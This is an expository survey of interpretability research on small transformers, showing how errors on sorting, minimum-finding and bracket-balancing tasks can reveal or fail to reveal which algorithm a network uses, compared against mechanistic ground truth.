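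In a single-stage network, the one working attention layer attends mostly to the correct next number and partly to several larger ones. On average, 3.6 numbers in the list get more than 4% of its attention. Sometimes a wrong number gets the most, but the network still answers correctly. Gatmiry and colleagues infer that attention narrows the list to a few candidates and the later parts of the network select the answer from them. The ablation confirms that the second attention layer isn't needed, but their explanation of the selection is still a hypothesis.

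In a two-stage network, how much each attention layer contributes to the answer depends on the gap size. Gatmiry and colleagues forced one layer or the other to attend to a chosen number and counted how often the network gave that number as its answer. At gaps of 20 or more, redirecting the second layer nearly always worked, while redirecting the first layer's direct contribution to the answer almost never did. At a gap of 1, redirecting either could work, but how often it did varied between networks.

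At intermediate gaps, the first layer seems to give the second an upper bound on the next number. To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues set the current number to 250 and made the first layer attend to various larger numbers. The second layer's attention usually peaked between 250 and the chosen number. The peak moved up as the chosen number did, then levelled off at about 300. So the second layer searches a narrow window instead of the whole list. At average gaps, it picks out the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first layer.

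### What decides the method

With $N = 128$ and starting weights at the same scale in both layers, 26% of 100 networks became two-stage. All of them did when the scale of the second layer's starting weights was raised from 0.01 to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights learns sooner. If the first layer solves the task early, training does not push the second to contribute.

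A larger range of numbers also favours the two-stage method, while longer embedding vectors favour the single-stage one. With $N = 256$, all the networks with embeddings of length 32 were two-stage, and none of those with length 80 were. Someone who knows these settings can often guess the method without seeing any errors, so an error-based diagnosis counts as a success only if it is more accurate than that guess.

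### Crowded lists

Single-stage and two-stage networks both sort random lists of 16 numbers without error, so their scores on these lists don't distinguish them. Perfect scores also fail to distinguish several rules in the bracket classifiers discussed later. But if the list is a shuffled run of consecutive integers, such as 41 to 56, single-stage networks fail and two-stage networks succeed.

Training almost never includes such lists. When a list contains $K$ different numbers from 1 to $N$, the average gap is $(N+1)/(K+1)$, and the chance that a given gap equals 1 is $K/N$. The table applies these formulas to $N = 256$. The last column gives the expected number of places where three consecutive integers all appear, which is $K(K-1)(K-2)/(N(N-1))$.

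| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Chance that a gap is 1 | Expected runs of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.05 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 3.8 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 31 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 254 |

The average training list contains about one gap of 1, but several numbers are rarely crowded together. Only about one list in twenty contains three consecutive integers. A list of 16 consecutive integers turns up about twice in $10^{23}$ lists, and Gatmiry and colleagues trained each network on roughly 250 million.

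Crowding is unavoidable in longer lists, so the single-stage network's attention spreads over more candidates. At eight times the training length, it spreads over 8.7 candidates, compared with only 3.1 in the first layer of a two-stage network. This explains why two-stage networks generalize to longer lists and single-stage networks do not. Long addition has a similar problem with inputs that are rare in random training data.

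An analyst who saw these errors could correctly conclude that the failing network has trouble separating numbers that are close together. Concluding that it sorts with one attention layer would also be correct for these networks, but the errors alone don't justify it. An analyst can only learn that these errors go with that method from a set of networks whose internals someone has already examined.

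### Where the symptom stops working

Whether single-stage networks make crowding errors depends on the training length. In an appendix, Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on lists of different lengths, all with $N = 256$, and tested them on runs of consecutive integers. When the training length was 12 or more, two-stage networks made no mistakes on any run. Single-stage networks trained on 32 numbers got 89% of the steps right on a fully consecutive list, which is about three or four wrong steps out of 31. Those trained on 64 numbers got every step right, so this test can't distinguish them from two-stage networks.

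Every network of either type handles gaps up to some size and fails abruptly on larger ones. The limit is lower for networks trained on longer lists, which contain fewer large gaps, and is typically higher for two-stage networks than for single-stage ones trained at the same length. An analyst can therefore infer little from a failure on a large gap without knowing the training length and having reference networks to compare with.

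Success on long lists doesn't prove that a network is two-stage either. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads instead of one, they found a setting in which every network was single-stage and sorted long lists well. Networks with two heads and only one layer also sorted long lists well. Among four-layer networks, those that relied on the first layer alone failed on long lists, while those that needed two, three or four layers all succeeded, so we can't tell from success how many layers a network uses.

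Some networks that resemble the two-stage type fail on long lists. Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, trained two-layer transformers on lists of up to 20 numbers. These sorted lists of the training lengths perfectly but got fewer than 1% of 100-number lists right. Awasthi and Gupta examined the vectors inside the network and found that it identifies the smallest number after the first attention layer. For each later step, the second attention layer picks out the current number and the next larger one, and the final MLP layer removes the current one. Gatmiry and colleagues note the resemblance to their two-stage networks. Unlike them, Awasthi and Gupta allowed repeated numbers and trained mostly on short lists, and either difference might explain the failure.

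The score can exaggerate such a failure. Awasthi and Gupta counted a list as correct only if every number was in place. If a network gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it sorts fewer than 1% of 100-number lists. A whole-list score of zero could therefore come from a network that is nearly right or one that is mostly wrong, so they also reported the edit distance, which measures how much the network's list must change to become correct.

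Ablation errors have the same problem. Removing the second attention layer of a two-stage network reduces its whole-list accuracy to about zero. But when Gatmiry and colleagues grouped the steps by gap, most of these networks still got every step with a gap of 1 right. In one detailed analysis, accuracy at a gap of 10 rose to about 70% for larger numbers, while accuracy at a gap of 50 was close to zero for numbers of any size. The whole-list score alone would not reveal this division of labour between the layers.

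### An earlier diagnosis from errors

Researchers used errors to study sorting transformers before anyone knew of the two methods. In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on lists of up to eight numbers from 0 to 255. Accuracy on 100-number lists was under 10%. Most errors were small, such as 54 for 53, which suggested that the networks had trouble telling close numbers apart. Plots of the attention weights showed that attention blurred after the eighth output, and the network often repeated the same number.

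Yan and colleagues then changed the network so that it could no longer attend to numbers it had already written, and the new version sorted 100-number lists without error. Gatmiry and colleagues later added the missing part of the explanation, that close numbers are rare at the training length and common beyond it. Yan and colleagues' diagnosis was useful, but they needed the attention plots as well as the errors to locate the problem, and nothing in the errors indicated that networks trained in the same way might search for the next number differently.

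### Numbers that were never in the list

Wrong answers can be more informative when two networks' algorithms differ more sharply. In an informal 2023 write-up, Qi and Zhong reverse-engineered one-layer networks with a single attention head that sort up to ten small integers. A network trained on lists without repeats picks the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. This method fails when numbers repeat, because the next number may equal the last.

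Another network, trained on lists with repeats, computes each place in the sorted list independently. For a list $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ and place $k$, counting from zero, it gives every possible answer $x$ the score

$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \min(0,\ a_i - x) + \left(k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)x$$

and chooses the $x$ with the highest score. For the list 3, 10 and the place $k = 1$, the score is 4.5 at $x = 3$, 8 at $x = 10$ and 7.5 at $x = 11$, so the answer is 10.

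This network made no errors in the first tests, so Qi and Zhong generated a million harder lists and found two that it sorted wrongly. One contained a single 0 and seven 9s, and the network's output was 0, then 5, then six 9s. A method that copies the next larger number from the list should never produce a 5 here, but a method that scores every possible number, including those not in the list, can. For the second position in the output, the formula's score rises by only half a point per unit between 0 and 9, so a slight distortion in what the network learned could give a number in between the highest score.

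A third network, which could see its earlier outputs, made similar errors. It turned a list of five 1s and five 9s into five 1s, an 8 and four 9s. Qi and Zhong think this network mixes the two methods, though they aren't certain. An impossible number like this 8 is therefore evidence that a network uses the scoring method at least partly, but it can't show that the network uses only that method.

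The two algorithms should also differ in what follows a mistake. If a network that looks for the next larger number skips one, it continues from the number it wrote instead, so the skipped number never appears and every later number moves up one place. The scoring network works out each place separately, so a mistake at one place doesn't affect the others. An analyst could look for this difference using only the networks' output lists.

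### Minimum-finding reverses the symptom

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the two-layer architecture to write only the smallest number in a list, which is the first step of sorting. They used lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096 and this time allowed repeats. Again, some networks needed the second attention layer and some didn't. But now the single-stage networks did better than the two-stage networks on long lists.

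Two-stage networks fail when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which is rare in lists of 16 but common in much longer ones. Single-stage networks handle this crowding better but have more trouble with duplicates. So an analyst who has learned from sorting that errors on crowded lists indicate a single-stage network would, in minimum-finding, mistake a two-stage network for a single-stage one.

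Gatmiry and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the duplicates. Attention weights are proportional to $e^{a}$, where $a$ is the score that the layer gives to a number. If the minimum has score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the second-smallest number has score $a_2$, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if $e^{a_1} > n e^{a_2}$, which means $a_1 - a_2 > \log n$. More copies therefore require a larger difference in scores.

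Measurements from networks that do the opposite task can show how quickly this becomes a problem. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied 151 one-layer networks that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The attention score rises by about 1.24 per unit, so each number gets about 3.4 times the attention of the number one below it.

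If the list contains one 50 and four 49s, the 49s together get more attention than the 50. A list of four has room for only three 49s beside a 50, so the problem never arose for these networks. Distinct numbers cause much less trouble. For the list 50, 49, 48 and so on, the weights relative to 50 are 1, 0.29, 0.08 and so on, which add up to no more than 1.41 however long the list is. The 50 therefore gets at least 71% of the attention. This would explain why a single attention layer can be safe with crowding but vulnerable to duplicates. The networks of Gatmiry and colleagues must distinguish 4,096 numbers and probably separate neighbours less sharply, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

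It remains unclear why the two-stage networks fail on crowded lists. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the extra layer helps with duplicates but hurts performance on crowded lists, but they didn't examine the internals of these networks as they did for the sorting ones. The ground truth here is whether a network needs its second attention layer and which kinds of input it gets wrong.

In a third task, the network repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits into the remaining sum. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better on larger sets of coins, but the connection was weaker and the networks formed more of a continuum. Although the tasks have a lot in common, how to infer the method from an error has to be worked out separately for each.

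### Specialised heads that errors may not reveal

Networks can also differ in how they share the work between heads within one layer. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained one-layer networks without MLP layers, usually with two heads, to sort ten different numbers from 0 to 50. The basic algorithm is always to attend to the smallest number larger than the current one and copy it. The heads share this work in three main ways:

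- In vocabulary-splitting, each head handles its own ranges of numbers.
- In copy-suppression, one head copies numbers from the whole range, and the other slightly lowers the scores of the numbers it attends to.
- In one-head sorting, one head does nearly everything and the other is almost switched off.

The gaps in the training lists largely determine which arrangement appears. Among datasets with an average gap of about 5, those with the least varied gaps produced one-head sorting, those with more varied gaps produced copy-suppression, and those with the most varied gaps produced vocabulary-splitting.

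The suppressing head has no visible effect on the network's answers for ordinary lists. When Urdshals and Urdshals ablated it, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose only slightly. The loss depends on the probability the network gives to the right answer, so it can change while every answer stays correct. A network with copy-suppression and one without it could therefore make the same mistakes on these lists, or none.

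Vocabulary-splitting is more likely to show up. Urdshals and Urdshals divided sorting steps into regions according to the current number, the next number and the head responsible. In the common regions, the loss was between 0.02 and 0.04, or a probability of about 97% for the right answer. In three regions with large gaps, which together make up less than 1% of training steps, it was between 0.30 and 0.62, or a probability of roughly 55% to 75%. A fourth large-gap region never occurred in training.

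We might therefore expect the mistakes of a network with vocabulary-splitting on large gaps to depend on where the gap falls in the range, and to change suddenly at the boundaries between the heads' ranges. Urdshals and Urdshals didn't look for this pattern, and they report losses instead of wrong answers. The pattern might also be hard to interpret, because the networks with different arrangements had mostly trained on lists with different gaps. A copy-suppression network trained on small gaps had a much higher loss on lists with larger ones, but the cause could be its training data rather than its heads.

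Their experiments do suggest a fairer comparison. Training on ordinary lists normally produces vocabulary-splitting, but when they trained a copy-suppression network further on those lists, it kept its copy-suppression. It could then be tested on the same unusual lists as a vocabulary-splitting network that had also finished its training on ordinary lists. If the two networks still made different mistakes, the difference would be better evidence about the heads, although their training histories would still differ. Both networks use the same basic algorithm, so even a successful diagnosis would recover only a detail of the implementation.

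## A bracket checker explained by its internal tests

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later in the string, as in `(()())`. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a small transformer to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and worked out which tests it applies. Because the network has only two possible answers, its wrong answers contain no clues like the offsets in modular addition or the impossible numbers in sorting. A diagnosis can use only which strings the network gets wrong.

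The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and each head can attend to brackets before and after its position. Redwood trained it on 100,000 strings. About 92% were random strings of even length, and the rest were special cases or strings that had fooled other networks. It is 99.99% accurate on random strings.

### The tests

People usually check brackets from left to right, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. Redwood's account of the network is close to this, but the network works from the right and uses proportions:

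1. A head in the first layer computes $p_i$, the proportion of opening brackets in the stretch from position $i$ to the end of the string. It spreads its attention about evenly over that stretch and adds nearly opposite vectors, $h_{open}$ and $h_{close}$, for the two kinds of bracket. The result is close to $(2p_i - 1)(h_{open} - h_{close})/2$, which is zero when the two kinds are equally common.
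2. The MLP layers turn these proportions into yes-or-no tests. The equal-count test asks whether $p_1 = \frac{1}{2}$. The nesting test asks whether $p_i \le \frac{1}{2}$ at every position.
3. Two later heads, the counting heads, pass on the result of the equal-count test, combined with a check that the first bracket is an opening one. A head in the last layer, the nesting head, passes on the result of the nesting test. The network answers "balanced" only if everything passes.

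For the string `())(()`, working from the right gives these values:

| Position | Stretch to the end | Opening brackets | $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | `)` | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 5 | `()` | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | `(()` | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | `)(()` | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | `))(()` | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | `())(()` | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

The counts are equal and the string starts with an opening bracket, but $p_4$ is above one half, so the string is unbalanced. Someone counting from the left would get 1, 0, −1 and reject it at the third bracket.

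### How much of the account holds up

Redwood tested the account with causal scrubbing, a method it had developed. Like activation patching, it replaces internal values with values from other inputs. The researchers first state which property of the string each part of the network depends on. They then replace each part's output with its output on a randomly chosen string that shares the property. If the account is right, the replacements should not worsen the network's performance.

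In the simplest version, the counting heads' outputs come from strings that give the same result on the equal-count test as the original string, and the nesting head's output comes from a string that gives the same result on the nesting test. Everything else comes from an unrelated string. Redwood measured the damage as the share of loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

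Here $L_{\text{intact}}$ is the network's ordinary loss, 0.0003, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when its answers are shuffled among the strings, 4.30.

| Account tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-count test and nesting test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, plus the first-bracket check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adding how the nesting test works at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
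| Most detailed account of both tests | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The most detailed account performs worse than the percentage suggests. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57. The Redwood researchers later conceded that their final account does worse than this constant guess and that they should have included the comparison. The position-by-position account of the nesting test also does worse than the constant guess.

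They still thought the result meaningful because the intact network is extremely confident, so when a replacement goes wrong, the network gives a confident wrong answer, which greatly increases the loss. Accuracy partly supports them, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time and the scrubbed network is right 82% of the time. But the ground truth for this network is incomplete. There is good evidence that particular heads carry the results of the two tests on random strings, but much weaker evidence about how the network computes the nesting test.

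Redwood also pointed out that they would not have learned from the 88% figure that the first-bracket check was missing. Strings that fail one test often fail another, so an account that names a slightly wrong property can score almost as well as the right one, and error-based diagnosis has the same problem.

### What correct answers can't reveal

The first-bracket check never changes the answer if the other tests work perfectly. A string that starts with a closing bracket fails the equal-count test if it has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. If the numbers are equal, the brackets after the first include one more opening bracket than closing ones, so $p_2$ is above one half and the string fails the nesting test. Networks with and without the check therefore give the same answer to every string, and testing their answers cannot tell them apart.

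The direction of the scan is hidden for a similar reason. When a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, a stretch at its end has too many opening brackets exactly when the part before it has too many closing ones, so both directions find the same fault. When the numbers are unequal, the two directions can disagree about the nesting test, but the equal-count test rejects the string anyway. One such string is `(()(()`, from arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, an unofficial companion to the ARENA course in AI safety engineering. The count from the left runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2 and never falls below zero, while the scan from the right finds a failure.

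Redwood learned about the first-bracket check by measuring each head's effect on the final answer. One of the counting heads pushed the answer towards "unbalanced" on strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but started with a closing bracket. A test that only compared the counts would have passed these strings.

### Proportions and length

Proportions and counts also give the same answers when the arithmetic is exact, but small inaccuracies affect them differently. Suppose a string of even length $n$ has one opening bracket too many, so that it has $n/2 + 1$ of them. Then

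$$p_1 - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{n/2 + 1}{n} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The smallest possible imbalance in bracket counts for a string of even length $n$ is $n/2 + 1$ brackets of one type and $n/2 - 1$ of the other. It shifts the proportion of opening brackets away from one half by 0.25 when $n = 4$, 0.1 when $n = 10$ and 0.025 when $n = 40$. A network that compares a slightly inaccurate proportion with one half should therefore make more mistakes on longer strings.

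The reverse inference is weak, because errors can grow with length for many reasons. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (Zavoral, Variš and Bojar, 2024) studied transformers that make simple edits to strings. The networks often handled sequences shorter than those in training but had great trouble with longer ones, even though nothing in the task involves proportions. The length of segments within a sequence also mattered, perhaps as much as the total length. A network that keeps an ordinary count and occasionally miscounts a bracket would also do worse on longer strings.

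A more specific test is to vary the imbalance as well as the length. Let $D$ be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so that $p_1 - \frac{1}{2} = D/(2n)$. Take strings of length 10 with $D = 2$, and ask which strings of length 40 should be equally hard:

- If the network compares proportions with a fixed inaccuracy, the answer is $D = 8$, because $8/80 = 2/20$.
- If it keeps a count with a fixed inaccuracy, the answer is $D = 2$, because length makes no difference.
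- If it keeps a count and makes small independent errors at each bracket, the typical error grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so the answer is $D = 4$.

An analyst could run this test without looking inside the network or using strings longer than those in training. The test is difficult because the network makes so few mistakes. If each bracket in a string of 40 is chosen by a coin toss, about 24% of strings have $D = 2$ or $D = -2$, so the training data includes many of the closest cases for the equal-count test. The inaccuracy may also vary with length, because the first-layer head's attention depends on position and string length. In that case, none of the three predictions would hold exactly.

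### Where the fault lies in the string

The nesting test is more useful because its margin depends on where the fault is. Consider strings of 40 brackets made of `()` pairs, with one pair replaced by a faulty `)(`. The numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and the nesting test fails at exactly one position. If $b$ pairs follow the fault, the suffix that fails has $2b + 1$ brackets, of which $b + 1$ are opening ones, so the proportion exceeds one half by $1/(4b+2)$. For a network that scanned from the left, the margin would instead be $1/(4a+2)$, where $a$ is the number of pairs before the fault.

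| Pairs before the fault | Pairs after it | Margin, scanning from the right | Margin, scanning from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.013 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 18 | 0.014 | 0.167 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.014 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.013 |

An inaccurate network that scans from the right should wrongly accept strings with early faults but reject those with late ones. One that scans from the left should do the opposite, and one that keeps a count with a fixed inaccuracy should make errors at about the same rate on all five strings. So the errors of a network that uses proportions could reveal its scan direction, which can't be inferred from correct answers.

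The first-bracket check could also show up in the network's errors. For a network that scans from the right, the hardest string in the table is the one that starts with a closing bracket, and the check catches exactly that string. A network with the check should reject it but still accept the almost identical string with one pair before the fault. Without the check, the two strings should be about equally hard. Training may have produced this logically unnecessary check because it catches the hardest string, although that is a guess.

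These margins come from Redwood's account, not measured errors, and the account is least reliable on the nesting test. The first-layer head also attends somewhat to brackets before its own position, and Redwood had to allow for this to improve its description of the test. The extra attention brings the proportions closer to one half when the counts are equal, so it would shrink the margins further.

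### Ablating one test

Ablation should also reveal features that are hard to see when the network answers correctly. If someone removed the nesting head and the rest of the network still worked as described, only the equal-count test and the first-bracket check would remain. The network would then wrongly accept `())(()` but still reject `)(()()`, and this difference would be evidence of the first-bracket check.

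Removing the counting heads would leave the nesting test. Scanning from the right, the damaged network would accept `()))`, because no stretch measured from the right end has more opening than closing brackets. It would reject `((()`. A network that scanned from the left would accept `((()` and reject `()))`. An analyst could therefore tell which way a network scans by checking whether the damaged version accepts strings with extra closing brackets or extra opening brackets.

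The actual errors would probably be messier, because the heads' functions overlap. Redwood found that one of the counting heads gives some evidence of imbalance on about half of the strings that fail only the nesting test. It also found that the nesting head classifies some strings that fail both tests as balanced. Many of these end in an opening bracket but have far more closing brackets overall, so the head's leaked attention hides the fault at the end. The counting heads still reject these strings, so the nesting head's mistakes on them don't change the network's answer.

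The ARENA course uses a bracket classifier with the same arrangement of layers and heads, and arena-in-12-weeks describes a similar overlap in it. One head in the last layer contributes most when the counts are unequal, and the other when the scan from the right finds a fault, but neither is limited to one rule. This description is based on a plot of 3,604 strings that excludes any starting with a closing bracket, so the plot can't show whether that network checks the first bracket.

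### Strings designed to fool the network

A researcher who knows the mechanism can use forward inference to design strings that should make it fail. The course companion lists adversarial examples, inputs chosen to make the network fail, among its optional exercises on the bracket classifier. Redwood suggested that a more precise description of the first-layer head's imperfect attention could help predict such strings.

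Given the table above, a natural string to test is `())(` followed by eighteen `()` pairs. It has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, starts with an opening bracket, and fails the nesting test at one position by only 0.014. If the network accepted it, that would support the account.

Someone who didn't know the account could explain the same mistake in several ways. The network might only count brackets without testing nesting, as some trained bracket classifiers do. It might have learned that strings full of `()` pairs are usually balanced. It might be scanning from the right with proportions, as Redwood believes. One adversarial string isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, just as one subtraction error isn't enough to identify a child's bug.

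The full set of five strings would do much better. A network that only counts accepts all of them, and so might one that relies on the frequency of `()` pairs. A network that scans from the right with proportions and checks the first bracket accepts only some of the strings with early faults and rejects the one whose fault comes first. Replacing the `()` pairs with deeper nesting such as `((()))` would show whether the familiar-looking pairs caused the mistakes. The backward inference might then succeed, but only because someone had varied the position of the fault and kept everything else the same. An analyst who collected mistakes on random strings would find about ten in every 100,000, mostly of different lengths and shapes.

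The network made most of its errors on the tricky strings in its training data, but Redwood restricted its account to random strings because the network's behaviour there was easier to explain. There is therefore no ground truth for most of the errors, and Redwood's account may not hold for them.

Researchers found evidence of this risk in a related experiment with transformers trained on balanced brackets. They simplified the networks' internal representations with standard tools, such as reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar vectors. A simplified version could match the full network closely on the training data but fail to capture its behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs.

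### Different attention, similar accuracy

Redwood's account describes one network, and another network trained on brackets may work differently. Theorists examined this in 2023 using Dyck languages, sets of balanced strings that can have several types of bracket, such as `([])`. The network predicts the next bracket, and to close one it must know the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Programmers would solve this with a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed. Researchers had therefore expected each position to attend to the opening bracket at the top of the stack, and earlier work had found such patterns.

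The theorists proved that very different attention patterns can solve these languages equally well. In their experiments, two-layer transformers that all reached at least 97% accuracy had visibly different second-layer attention patterns, and the typical pattern did not match a stack. They concluded that inspecting attention patterns or single weight matrices in isolation is not a reliable way to find a transformer's algorithm.

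If two such networks give the same answers, their errors can't reveal the attention pattern either. The result also casts doubt on any ground truth based only on attention plots. Redwood's account is less open to this doubt because Redwood tested it by replacing internal values.

Some networks do depend on the stack-like pattern. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied networks in which each closing bracket attends almost entirely to the top of the stack. Blocking that attention link severely damaged the network's performance. Directions inside the network from which facts about the nesting could be read mattered less to its behaviour. These results are compatible with the 2023 proof, which shows that a network need not use the stack pattern. Researchers therefore have to establish the mechanism separately for each network before using it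 to score a diagnosis.

A network's errors can also make its parts seem less capable than they are. In CodeLlama-7b, a language model trained on code, researchers found many components that help close brackets correctly. Most were accurate only on a narrow range of inputs and added noise on others. But one attention head did better on a set of synthetic bracket problems than the whole model. Someone who saw only the model's mistakes might conclude that it had never learned to match brackets, when part of it had and other parts interfered with its output.

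## Bracket classifiers: three rules behind one training score

Redwood's researchers reverse-engineered one bracket checker, while Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 and compared their answers on a kind of string that never appeared in training. Like the sorting networks, these models had almost the same score on ordinary inputs and disagreed on unusual ones. Here, though, the researchers chose the unusual inputs to distinguish between two known rules, and they found a third rule in the answers.

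### Two rules that agree in training

The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, in any order. The nested rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The models learn to accept the half of the training strings that satisfy both rules and reject the other half, which satisfy neither. Either rule therefore classifies every training string correctly. The 1,000 test strings satisfy only the equal-count rule.

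| String | Kind | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | training, satisfies both | accept | accept | accept |
| `(()(()` | training, satisfies neither | reject | reject | accept |
| `)(()))` | training, satisfies neither | reject | reject | reject |
| `())(()` | test | accept | reject | accept |
| `)(()()` | test | accept | reject | reject |

Li and colleagues treat rejection as the correct answer on the test strings, so a model's accuracy is the share of those strings it rejects. A model that only counts should reject 0%, and one that checks nesting should reject 100%.

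The models are small transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, unlike in Redwood's checker. Li and colleagues also varied weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training unless they help the network fit the data. They trained 15 models for each of the 18 combinations of settings, using five sets of random starting weights and three orderings of the data. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same two kinds they were trained on.

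### The unplanned third rule

Li and colleagues mapped the models, placing those that gave similar probabilities for the 1,000 test strings close together. One cluster rejected almost none of the strings, as the equal-count rule predicts. Another rejected most of them, as the nested rule predicts, though usually not all. The models in a third cluster agreed on nearly every string and rejected about 55% of them. They accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected those that began with a closing one.

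The 55% follows from how the researchers made the test strings. They shuffled equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and discarded any nested results. Among all shuffles of $m$ pairs, half begin with a closing bracket, and a fraction $1/(m+1)$ are nested. Every nested string begins with an opening bracket, so discarding those raises the share that begin with a closing bracket to

$$\frac{1/2}{1 - 1/(m+1)} = \frac{m+1}{2m}.$$

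The strings average about 20 brackets, or $m = 10$, which gives exactly 55%.

The rejection rate alone would not have identified the rule. By symmetry, a model that rejected every string ending in an opening bracket would also reject 55%, and so might a model that had half learned to check nesting. Li and colleagues examined copies of the models saved during training. One-layer models that rejected between 54% and 56% almost always judged by the first symbol. Some two- and three-layer models passed through the same range without using that rule.

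Error analysis succeeded here. Li and colleagues had designed their test around two rules. By comparing the models' answers string by string instead of relying on a score, they found a third rule that nobody had planned for.

### A leftover circuit

The test answers alone might suggest that these models classify strings by their first bracket. That diagnosis is correct for the test strings but badly wrong for the strings the models were trained on. On the training strings, the rule would wrongly accept the half of the unbalanced strings that begin with an opening bracket, which would give 75% accuracy overall, whereas the models get more than 99%.

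Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a vestigial circuit, a leftover from early training that the model later learned to suppress on ordinary strings but not on the test strings. All the first-symbol models have one layer and no weight decay, and they make up at least a dozen of the 30 models with those settings. By the end of training, none of the 60 one-layer models with weight decay rejected any test strings, as the equal-count rule predicts. This fits the idea that weight decay removes circuits the network no longer needs. Many one-layer models without weight decay also seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase when their accuracy on ordinary strings was already above 99%.

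There is good evidence that the circuit is surplus, but weaker evidence that the model suppresses it on ordinary strings. A model could accept a string only if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. It would get every training string right, because the unbalanced ones all have unequal counts. On the test strings, where the counts are always equal, only the first-bracket test would matter, so the model would give the same answers as a first-symbol model. The counting heads in Redwood's checker pass on this combination. The model's answers would therefore be the same whether it suppresses a shortcut or always applies a check that is usually redundant. A better test would be to compare the model's logits on unbalanced strings that differ only in their first bracket, since an active check should affect the model's confidence even when the answer stays the same.

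### What decides the rule

Depth and weight decay matter most in determining which rule a model learns. Of the 66 models that rejected none of the test strings, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. No one-layer model learned the nested rule, most two-layer models came close to it, and three-layer models varied widely. Weight decay pushed one- and three-layer models towards the equal-count rule but two-layer models towards the nested one, so it doesn't always favour the rule that looks simpler to us.

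A known construction suggests why one layer isn't enough. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a two-layer transformer that checks nesting. In its first layer, every position attends equally to itself and all earlier brackets, which shows which kind of bracket is more common so far. The first layer of Redwood's checker does the same from the right. A second layer then gathers these results. In a one-layer network, the final position attends to the brackets before any position has computed a running balance. It can easily compare the totals, but it has no record of whether the balance ever fell below zero. This doesn't prove that one layer could never check nesting, but it fits what the 90 one-layer models learned.

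The share of test strings a model rejected could also change by more than 90 percentage points when only the random starting weights or the order of the training data changed. The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference, but the kind of network did. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time, and every one of them rejected more than 60% of the test strings.

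"Nested" is a loose label. Only 28 of the 270 models rejected at least 90% of the test strings, and only three rejected them all. A model that rejects 90% still wrongly accepts about a hundred, and those could be more informative about its method than the 900 it gets right. Since these models can only look backwards, any that use proportions, as Redwood's checker does, must compute them from the left and so should tend to miss faults late in the string.

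Li and colleagues assign each model to a rule based on its answers to the test strings, so the rule isn't an independent ground truth for error-based diagnoses that use the same answers. We have to look inside the models for independent evidence.

### Attention heads that work against the rule

Li and colleagues looked at how the position after the last bracket, where the model gives its answer, distributes its attention. They compared this with the depth of each bracket, which is the running count from the left. In `())(()`, the depths are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0. A string that dips below zero can't be nested, so a head that treats negative depths differently from the rest appears to be checking for nesting. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it separates the two groups in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. There are two main types:

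- A **negative-depth detector** attends more to brackets at negative depth. In `())(()`, that is the third bracket.
- A **sign-matching head** attends to brackets whose depth has the same sign as the last one, with zero counting as positive. In `())(()`, the last depth is 0, so the head attends to every bracket except the third.

The two types behave alike on strings that end below depth 0 but in opposite ways on the test strings, which all end at depth 0.

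Among the models with hierarchical heads on ordinary strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only negative-depth detectors, 8% had both and 2% had neither. Hierarchical heads never appeared in one-layer models or in the first layer of deeper models. Two- and three-layer models with at least one hierarchical head were more likely to follow the nested rule.

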